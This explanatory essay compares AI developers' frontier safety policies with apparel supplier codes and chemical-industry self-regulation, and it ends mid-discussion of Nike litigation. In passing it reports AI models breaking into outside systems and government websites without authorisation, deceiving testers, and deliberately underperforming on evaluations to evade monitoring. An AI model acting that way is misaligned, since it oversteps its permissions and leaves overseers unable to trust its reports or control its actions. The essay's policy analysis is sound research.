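# How AI developers' safety policies differ from apparel supplier codes, and what the sweatshop record can still teach

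## What are apparel supplier codes and AI safety policies, and why are they compared?

A supplier code sets out a clothing brand's labour and safety standards for the independent factories that make its goods. An AI safety policy sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its own models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Brands adopted supplier codes in the 1990s, after campaigners began linking famous labels to sweatshops. AI safety policies are much newer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Two years later, twelve companies had one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

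Apparel supplier codes and AI safety policies both began as voluntary commitments. In each, a company wrote down what it would do about a harm that outsiders blamed on it or feared from it, and then the company, or someone it paid, checked whether it was keeping its word. Because of this similarity, people often cite the apparel record in arguments about AI. Clothing brands have had some thirty years to keep or break their promises, and researchers have spent much of that time counting how often they kept them.

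### How a supplier code works

Clothing brands contract out nearly all their production to a scattered network of factories, according to *A Review of Private Regulation*, the sociologist Esbenshade's 2012 survey of a decade of research. Contracts are short, and each factory sews for several brands at once. She cites Don Wells's estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 export factories, or closer to a million counting small workshops. A supplier code gives a brand a way to set conditions for the workers in these factories, who are employed by the factory owner.

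The brand writes the code, usually alone. Vandenbroucke reported in *The Evolution of Codes of Conduct to Ensure Labor Rights* (2024) that nearly 80 percent of European multinationals had one. She found that about 90 percent of codes mention child labour, forced labour and discrimination, while 70 percent mention trade union rights or collective bargaining. Codes were less common in apparel, at least around 2010. Esbenshade cites Ana Wetterberg's estimate that about a quarter of apparel companies had their own code. Fewer inspected their factories, and fewer still had joined a body such as the Fair Labor Association, in which companies and campaign groups agree on common standards.

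The factory then accepts the code as a condition of getting orders. Sometimes the brand writes the code into the supply contract, but sometimes it never raises the subject with the supplier, which Vandenbroucke calls "symbolic adoption". There is little bargaining in either case. The brand sets the standard and the supplier must meet it, often at its own expense, so a brand can demand a second fire exit without paying more per shirt.

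The next step is the social audit, an inspection of the factory's working conditions, which the brand or the factory usually pays for. The inspector may be on the brand's staff or work for a commercial firm; accounting firms entered the business early. Much less often, the inspector belongs to an independent group with a background in labour rather than business. Inspectors walk the floor, read the wage and time records and talk to workers. The location of these interviews matters, and independent monitors are better placed to hold them away from the plant, out of a supervisor's hearing. Factory managers have learned many ways to deceive brand and commercial inspectors.

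Finally, the brand responds to the report by demanding corrections and inspecting again. If nothing improves, it can withdraw its orders. Withdrawal is the only serious sanction in the system, and it partly hurts the workers the code is meant to protect. As Esbenshade points out, workers have no formal role in the process except as informants, and a worker who speaks honestly may lose her job and cause the plant to lose its orders.

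### How an AI safety policy works

An AI safety policy is written by a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and that same company, rather than a supplier, has to obey it. Anthropic calls its policy a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own a preparedness framework. Google DeepMind has a frontier safety framework, of which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version. The core of such a policy is a promise that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have a matching safeguard in place before it goes further.

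OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because in 2026 the company had to apply it to a model at the highest danger level the framework defines. The text described here is version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

Like its counterparts, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with catastrophic risk, meaning severe harm such as mass casualties or very large economic damage. Lesser harms fall under other rules. OpenAI defines catastrophic harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Those figures are not universal, even within OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that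 the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI first chooses which AI abilities to track. It tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and "AI self-improvement", meaning the ability to speed up AI research. An ability qualifies only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be unachievable with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in the 2025 revision and, as Fortune (2025) reported, now handles it through its terms of service and monitoring after release.

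Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such systems given only a high-level goal.

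OpenAI then evaluates whether a model has crossed a threshold. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have done so. If staff want more evidence, they can order slower work, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or trials by outside evaluators. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders.

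Before releasing a model with a High rating, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and for all three abilities OpenAI's stated rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The safeguards must address harm from both malicious users and misaligned models, which act on aims their makers did not intend. OpenAI can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it and restricting access to trusted customers. To guard against misalignment, it can confine the system, require human approval for risky actions and use another AI to monitor it.

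The committee makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. OpenAI specifies that the committee cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Outside experts may test or advise when OpenAI asks them, but they have no vote.

The full sequence took place in August and September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward, and a hold on its largest planned run. It did this partly because of Astra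 and partly because OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) records a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks from known flaws, and two previously unknown flaws that the model found and used during a private test. In the same notice OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra two days later, but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, OpenAI admitted that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being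 detected.

OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first public notice. It slowed down, and it says the new security work brought great cost and delay to its research, so the policy had a practical effect. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it, assessed the safeguards and made the decision to release.

Finally, OpenAI can change the rules. It commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Fortune reported that, before the 2025 revision, the company had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. It may now release a model rated High if the safeguards are adequate. It may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. In the same 2025 text, OpenAI expected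 to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, with Astra at the threshold, it said a broader revision was still to come. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still drafting a framework for the safety evidence that should come before a training run.

Anthropic revises its policy more often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original version the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy, adding published safety goals and regular risk reports. In April it clarified that it remains free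 to pause even where the policy does not require it, which is different from promising to pause.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would reach 54 percent. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would score poorly. Vague wording still makes it harder to hold a company to its word, and the researchers found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most expensive steps, including pausing.

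### What the sweatshop record shows

Esbenshade credits supplier codes with some improvement in the payment of legally required wages and benefits, less child labour, and better health and safety. The codes did little for pay above the legal minimum, and less for the right to organise. A 2007 study by Barrientos and Smith, which she reviews, covered 23 worksites in four countries, all producing for members of the Ethical Trading Initiative. It found progress on safety, working hours and required wages, but none on a living wage, freedom of association or collective bargaining. Workers across the industry continued to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in unpaid wages and severance.

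So the gains were mostly in things that an inspector can see and a factory can fix cheaply. The public also paid more attention to such problems. When Mark Anner searched major American newspapers from 1996, he found 314 articles that linked sweatshops with child labour and eight that linked them with the right to organise.

The best-known statistical test is by Richard Locke and two colleagues, who analysed 800 audits of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries and found in 2007 that monitoring alone had little effect. Factories complied more where the rule of law was stronger, and where the brand was willing to negotiate over schedules and help with productivity. Compliance was also better at factories visited by the brand's production and quality staff, but visits from its social responsibility staff showed no such link. These are correlations, and Esbenshade cautions that factories in stricter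 countries may have complied because they expected a state inspection. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University, in his 2021 book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, likewise found from later company data that brands' elaborate programmes were still only weakly linked to better conditions.

There are exceptions. Workers at the Alta Gracia factory in the Dominican Republic had a union contract and earned over three times the minimum wage. In Honduras, workers dismissed by the clothing company Russell got their jobs back after a long campaign. Management scholars also tend to interpret the evidence more favorably than sociologists do. Esbenshade called codes "a salve, not a cure" before the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013.

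Researchers usually give four reasons for the poor results. First, brands have weak control over their suppliers, since a factory with many customers and no assurance of future orders has little reason to change its practices for one of them. Second, brands insist on low prices and quick delivery, which pushes factories to violate the brands' own codes. Third, poor audits let violations pass, because the company that hires the inspector would rather not find much, and inspections easily turn into box-ticking. Fourth, workers have almost no part in writing or enforcing the codes, though they know what happens in the factory every day.

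### When does a difference between the two cases matter?

The inference that needs testing is short: voluntary codes failed in apparel, so AI safety policies will fail.

Apparel codes worked modestly where compliance was visible and cheap, and hardly at all where it would have meant giving up serious money or power. That record supports a more exact prediction than that AI safety policies will simply fail. Developers will publish policies, run evaluations and release reports, all quite conscientiously, but will back down when keeping a promise would mean giving up a product launch or their lead over a rival. This prediction is harder to refute because it is compatible with a great deal of sincere safety work. OpenAI's August pause is some evidence against it, though a delay of a few weeks is a mild test.

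Even the repaired inference may fail, depending on what kind of argument it is. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two cases, such as those between a supplier code and a safety policy, or between an audit and an evaluation. Vertical relations connect the features of a single case with its outcome, as when short contracts and low prices lead to unpaid overtime. Horizontal similarities are easy to find but prove little by themselves. Hesse held that the vertical relation in the familiar case must be causal, and that the argument fails if the new case is known to lack something essential to that cause.

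Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) sets a stricter requirement for arguments from analogy. Anyone making such an argument must first state the "prior association", the exact connection between features and outcome in the known case. They must then have some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. Bartha calls this second requirement the potential for generalisation. The argument is seriously weakened if the new case lacks a factor that is essential to the prior association. Differences that play no part in that association do not weaken the argument, however striking they are.

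The prior association in this comparison is the set of four explanations for the poor results in apparel. A difference between apparel and AI is therefore relevant if it changes the mechanism that produced those results. A simple way to test this is to imagine that the clothing trade had always been like AI development in that respect, and to ask whether the codes would have turned out differently, and why.

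One industry makes clothes and the other makes software, but that difference is trivial by itself because none of the four explanations depends on the product being clothing. If the brands had ordered toys or cut flowers, the contracts could have been just as short, the prices as low and the inspectors as dependent on whoever paid them. In fact, Barrientos and Smith's 23 worksites were not all garment factories. Someone who thinks software matters has to name the property that matters, such as how hard it is to inspect, and then apply the test to that property.

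AI developers write safety policies for their own staff, whereas apparel brands wrote codes for factories they didn't own. This difference is relevant because one explanation for the codes' failures is that brands had too little control over the factories. A brand that ran its own factory could have told the manager to unlock a fire door. But direct control doesn't guarantee that rules will work. The owners of the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York ran it themselves, and a locked door still contributed to the deaths of 146 people in a fire there in 1911. Control makes a promise easier to keep, but it doesn't make an owner want to keep it, and price competition would have put as much pressure on an owner as on a contractor.

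The Triangle case points to a limit of the test, which is that several causes may each have been enough to make the codes fail. If price pressure alone was enough, removing weak control would have changed little. If the codes failed only because all four causes were present, removing any one would have prevented the failure. Research on apparel has not settled which is true. Locke's Nike results suggest that at least two things mattered, since both the strength of local law and the trading relationship were associated with better compliance.

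A relevant difference can also make the apparel record too pessimistic a guide to AI, if it removes a cause of failure, or too optimistic, if it makes a cause worse. Four differences bear closely enough on the explanations for failure to be examined in full. Three are plainly connected to them. The fourth, that the harm from AI lies in the future, is less obviously connected. It matters mainly for price pressure, because in apparel, critics could weigh injured workers and burned factories against the savings. The last column gives only a first impression.

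| Difference | Explanation of failure it touches | Apparel record as a guide, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| The AI policy binds its own author | Weak control over suppliers | Too gloomy |
| Breaches are hard to see from outside | Poor audits | Too hopeful |
| The harm lies mostly in the future | Price pressure from buyers, with no visible victims to weigh against it | Too hopeful |
| The staff who could report a breach are not an affected workforce | Excluded workers | Unclear: AI staff have more bargaining power than garment workers but less of a personal grievance |

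## What changes when a company writes rules for itself instead of for its suppliers?

In apparel, the brand writes the code, but the factory has to follow it, and an auditor checks whether it does.

An AI developer does all of this itself. Anthropic has documented its arrangements most fully. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 percent for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, this executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. The equivalent in a clothing company would be one employee who helps to draft the code, helps to run the factory and handles the complaints.

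The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. They need explicit approval from the board and trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. There are some safeguards against self-dealing. Staff can report anonymously, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the officer.

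OpenAI has brought in outside assessors whose role is closer to an auditor's. In November 2026 it began a pilot in which four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on conflicts of interest, talks with employees and publication. These assessors may turn out to be better than many factory inspectors, but they still have no brand to report to and no purchase orders to withdraw.

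### How much is direct control worth?

A brand that finds a locked fire exit at a supplier's factory can say, with some truth, that it doesn't own the building and buys only part of what the factory makes. An AI developer can't say that about its own operations. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A brand has far less control over hundreds of independent suppliers.

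Developers have less control over what their models do. OpenAI admitted that before the break-in it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. By Anthropic's account, the model kept treating its environment as simulated even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

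A developer can say that some outcomes are outside its control. It can't guarantee that nobody will trick a model into giving dangerous help, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges this. But it can run a test before release, or hold a model back until a safeguard is ready. Promises to do these things are the core of an AI safety policy, and a company that breaks one does so by choice.

Writing rules for yourself also changes who pays for them. Strict rules cost a brand little, since the factory often pays to meet them, but a developer pays to meet its own. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. One would therefore expect developers to write looser rules than brands do, and to break them less often. The discretionary wording that Stelling and colleagues found fits the expectation of looser rules. Whether developers break their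 rules less often is hard to check, because a company can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" doing something.

### When does a firm keep its own rule?

When obeying a rule becomes expensive, the firm can obey anyway, break the rule and hope to get away with it, or change the rule.

Let G be what the firm gains by not obeying, such as the revenue from launching a product now instead of in two months. If it breaks the rule, it gets G but risks a penalty. Call the chance that someone catches and punishes it p, and the loss if that happens L, so that the expected penalty is p times L, or pL. If it rewrites the rule, it gets G and pays R, the cost of rewriting, which might consist of bad press, angry staff and suspicious regulators. Obeying is the baseline, worth zero. Breaking the rule is then worth G − pL, and rewriting it is worth G − R. A firm that cares only about the payoff will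 obey only if both are negative:

G < pL and G < R

Suppose a factory would save $50,000 by not building a fire exit, and there is a 5 percent chance that an auditor notices and the brand cancels $600,000 in orders. The expected penalty is $30,000, less than the savings, so the factory doesn't build the exit. If better audits raise the chance to 10 percent, the expected penalty becomes $60,000 and the factory builds it. The factory can't avoid the penalty by rewriting the brand's code, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own safety policy.

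Suppose a developer's policy requires a two-month delay that would cost it $400 million. If the company secretly breached the policy, it would face a 50 percent chance of exposure, which would cost $1 billion. The expected penalty is $500 million, more than the cost of the delay. But if revising the policy would cost only $100 million in embarrassment, the company would save $300 million by revising it instead of accepting the delay. Making exposure certain would double the expected penalty for a secret breach, but the company would still revise. If revision cost $450 million, the company would accept the delay.

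A heavier penalty for breach stops helping once pL is larger than R. Reformers in apparel could reasonably concentrate on better inspection and firmer sanctions. In AI, even perfect inspection and enforcement can fail to prevent the conduct if the company can easily change its rules to permit it first.

| | Factory under a supplier code | Developer under its own AI safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of being caught and punished | The auditor and the brand, against a manager who may hide violations | Largely the developer, through what it tests, records and publishes; also staff, outside assessors and regulators |
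| L, the loss if that happens | The brand, by cutting orders; less if the factory has other customers | Customers, investors, courts and regulators |
| R, the cost of rewriting the rule | Out of the factory's hands, since the brand owns the code | Management and the board, subject to public reaction and any legal limits |

For most AI developers L is uncertain. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the value of the invented launch above, though a lawsuit or a lost contract could cost far more. A brand can punish a factory for being unsafe, but an AI company's customers may instead punish it for delays. Nolan describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as worried that slowing down too much would send customers to a rival's more capable model.

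This model is crude because it treats a company as one calculating person, though companies contain people who disagree, and because it leaves out conviction. If a company's leaders believe that a premature release could cause a disaster, they will subtract that harm from G, and if nothing is left, they will obey the rule without enforcement. The inequality therefore describes how much protection the rule gives when the company's own motives don't already determine whether it will obey.

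### Are release dates like delivery dates?

In apparel, the company that wrote the code also puts price and deadline pressure on its suppliers. A brand's buyers want the shirts by Friday while its social responsibility staff want no forced overtime, and the factory manager has to satisfy both. The brand could relieve the pressure by paying more or waiting longer. Locke's Nike results suggest that flexible schedules helped.

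A developer chooses its own release dates, but its rivals set the pace. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and, within weeks, two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at reported valuations of around a trillion dollars. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had insisted only days before that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks.

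In one way, an AI company can resist the pressure to launch on schedule more easily than a factory can resist a delivery deadline. Its chief executive can decide to postpone a launch, and no buyer will charge a late fee. But a factory owner who needs another week can ask the brand for it, while a developer that needs another month has no buyer to bargain with and would have to ask its competitors to wait.

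Some people in the industry want an outside authority that could make every company slow down. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The letter is fairly good evidence that the competitive pressure is real, since a company that felt free to slow down alone would have less reason to ask for help. But asking for help is also convenient for a company that would rather not be the first to slow down.

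### What have developers rewritten?

These policies normally allow the company to revise them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists both conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy among their shared features. Many policies thus contain a promise to stop and a way of changing that promise. Updating makes sense in a field where a two-year-old test may be useless, but it is hard to tell whether a revision keeps the policy current or weakens the company's commitment.

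The second version of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, contained changes that could be read as either adaptation or backsliding. The company added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. It also lengthened one of its intervals between full evaluations from three months of accumulated improvements to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing. A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently now prompted more evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first set, didn't warrant them. These reasons are plausible, but only Anthropic was in a good position to assess them. Anthropic does keep a change log, but Stelling and colleagues found that across the industry some commitments had weakened without clear justification,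 and that missing change logs made it hard for outsiders to tell adaptation from backsliding.

The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went further. The original promise to pause was meant to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and the new version dropped that unconditional aim. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its new safety roadmap contains public goals that the company explicitly says are not hard commitments. Anthropic also stopped listing required controls for future capability levels because it found such lists too rigid.

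Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. An apparel factory owner could make much the same argument about paying for fire exits when a competitor without them wins the orders.

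The argument may be right, but every developer can make it about every other developer. If each one waits for proof that the rest are safe, none has to move first. The effect of a lone pause on total risk depends on how far ahead the pausing company is, how much its safety work is worth, and whether its rivals would follow. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional promise before anyone could see what a rival would do if the promise took effect. The summer's pauses don't settle whether rivals would follow, because both companies were reacting to dangerous incidents of their own and neither was plainly copying the other.

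Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

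These commitments leave a large gap. If Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, neither of its promises to delay applies, because it isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong protections. Yet this is the case in which many people would most want a promise to bind. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Each promise to delay requires clear or strong evidence, so the company will tend not to be bound when it lacks that information either.

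OpenAI takes the opposite approach to the same problem. It keeps the stricter rule as its default, but a clause lets it lower its requirements after a rival's release. It must announce the change publicly, which makes the clause harder to use quietly. In the inequality, though, such a clause lowers R when G is highest, because a competitor has just launched and customers are looking at its product. The policy also already contains the justification for a change. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that standards across the industry could sink together as a result.

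Both companies have a reasonable defence. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and earlier versions already warned that it might relax key commitments if rivals didn't match them. People who thought it couldn't back out were mistaken from the start. On this view, the 2026 text describes more accurately how much the company was ever going to promise. The new version also added things that outsiders can use: risk reports every three to six months, and a full outside review when a report covers the most capable models and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

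Revisions can also tighten the rules. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety evidence before a training run continues, whereas its framework had focused mostly on release.

### Does the shelved Astra model show that self-restraint works?

On the day OpenAI published that proposal, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

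OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far against the pessimistic view of self-written rules. Observers expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, as Gangwar reported. Its persistence contributed to both its value and its danger, so OpenAI couldn't easily remove the problem and keep the product. The company found the fault in internal tests, before any outsider had access to the model.

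This was not the only case. OpenAI confirmed the two-week training pause over the summer in its own notices, but didn't give exact dates. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 1 September OpenAI reported that it had restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Beaumont reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

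A sceptic can point out that these decisions came at an unusual moment. The Hugging Face break-in had made OpenAI's safety practices front-page news, its staff were signing open letters, and another embarrassing model could have damaged a share sale, so the expected penalty for a bad release was high. The company also perhaps gave up less than it seems, since GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier and was still available. A company could shelve the next version under those conditions and still release a dangerous model in a quieter year, when a rival was ahead and it had nothing new to sell.

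It is also unclear how much the written policy influenced the decision. Jain spoke of a bar for safety and alignment. Deceptiveness is not one of the three abilities that OpenAI tracks, although the framework does require safeguards against misaligned models at its higher danger levels. The people in charge may have been using good judgment more than following a rule. That is welcome, but it gives outsiders little basis for holding their successors to the same standard.

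Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already made this complaint about the August pauses. He called them a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Both critics object that OpenAI was free to choose otherwise, though neither thinks it chose wrongly.

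The Astra decision is evidence against applying the sweatshop record unchanged to AI developers. A brand could uphold its supplier code without ever withdrawing one of its own products, because the factory had to make the corrections. OpenAI bore the cost itself and could act at once because it had direct control. Two turbulent months at one company are too little evidence to tell whether direct control makes such decisions common, but an older industry has a longer record on this question.

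### The chemical industry's rules for its own plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning. Companies had to adopt the codes to belong to the association. Responsible Care is a closer precedent for AI safety policies than supplier codes are, because the companies were making promises about plants they owned and ran.

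King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care's promises reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 American facilities, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic releases that plants must report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Members also tended to be dirtier to begin with, which suggests that some firms joined because they needed a better reputation.

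That last fact complicates the comparison, since firms that choose to join may differ from others in ways that affect their later pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with statistical instruments, which are outside factors that affect whether a firm joins but shouldn't directly affect how much its plants pollute. Across more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that members' plants put out about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable non-members' plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year. The exact figure depends on how good the instruments are, but the results of both studies are in the same direction.

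So owning the plant wasn't enough. R was high because a single member couldn't easily rewrite the association's codes. But in those years members largely assessed their own progress, and the association had no effective sanction for those that fell behind. With pL close to zero, a firm could neglect a code and had no need to revise it. An AI developer faces more scrutiny and can change its own policy, so its failures are more likely to take the form of revisions.

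The same two economists found a much more encouraging result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that taking part in Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by roughly two thirds. One plausible explanation is that a company gains less by neglecting a rule when much of the harm would fall on the company itself. An explosion wrecks its equipment and injures its workers, while routine emissions drift over to the neighbours.

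If that explanation is right, AI developers should be more reliable about dangers that hurt them directly. A model that escapes its test environment can damage the developer's own systems, and in the summer of 2026 such an event quickly brought training to a halt. A stranger who uses a model to help make a weapon harms people who may have no connection with the company. The developer's reputation would still suffer, and it might face consequences in court, but only if someone traced the harm to the model. This second danger looks more like air pollution, which Responsible Care handled badly.

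In the mid-2000s the chemical association began requiring members to have outsiders certify their management systems, which made it harder to join and then do nothing. But these certifiers check whether a company has a working process for setting and reviewing its goals, and a plant with an excellent process can still pollute more than other plants. The outside compliance review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has a similar limit. Under the policy, it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe, and Anthropic's management can propose changes to those procedures, which its board can approve.

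## Can anyone enforce the promise against the company that made it?

In 2005, factory workers employed by Wal-Mart suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua tried to hold the retailer to its own supplier code, "Standards for Suppliers," which it had included in its supply contracts since 1992. They alleged that their employers violated the code, that Wal-Mart knew this, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced the violations. They also said that only 8 percent of audits in 2004 were unannounced and that inspectors faced pressure to write good reports about bad factories.

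In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that all of this was true, and the workers still lost. They had relied on a sentence in the code saying Wal-Mart would take "affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", which they read as a promise to monitor the factories for their benefit. Judge Gould pointed out that the sentence came under the heading "Right of Inspection", and that the contract listed penalties for suppliers that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. He concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not accepted a duty to. The workers also couldn't enforce the suppliers' promise of decent conditions against Wal-Mart, because the suppliers had made that promise to Wal-Mart.

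The workers also argued that Wal-Mart was their joint employer. Under California law, a joint employer needed day-to-day authority over their work, and Gould held that setting prices, deadlines and quality standards didn't amount to that. Their negligence claims failed because Wal-Mart had no duty to protect them, and its voluntary inspections didn't create one. A claim to Wal-Mart's profits failed because the connection between a retailer and its suppliers' employees was too remote.

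An AI developer has no independent factory to blame, so it would find some of these defences harder to use. But anyone trying to enforce an AI safety policy as a contract would be worse off than the Wal-Mart workers, who could at least point to a signed agreement that contained the code. An AI safety policy is normally a document on the company's website, and the public is not a party to it.

### Can a court punish a misleading statement about safety?

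Nike had already lost an important ruling on a different legal theory. In the late 1990s, after press reports of low pay, abuse and toxic fumes in its suppliers' factories, Nike defended itself in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It said the workers earned double the local minimum wage on average, received free meals and health care, and were protected from physical and sexual abuse. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that such statements were false or misleading.

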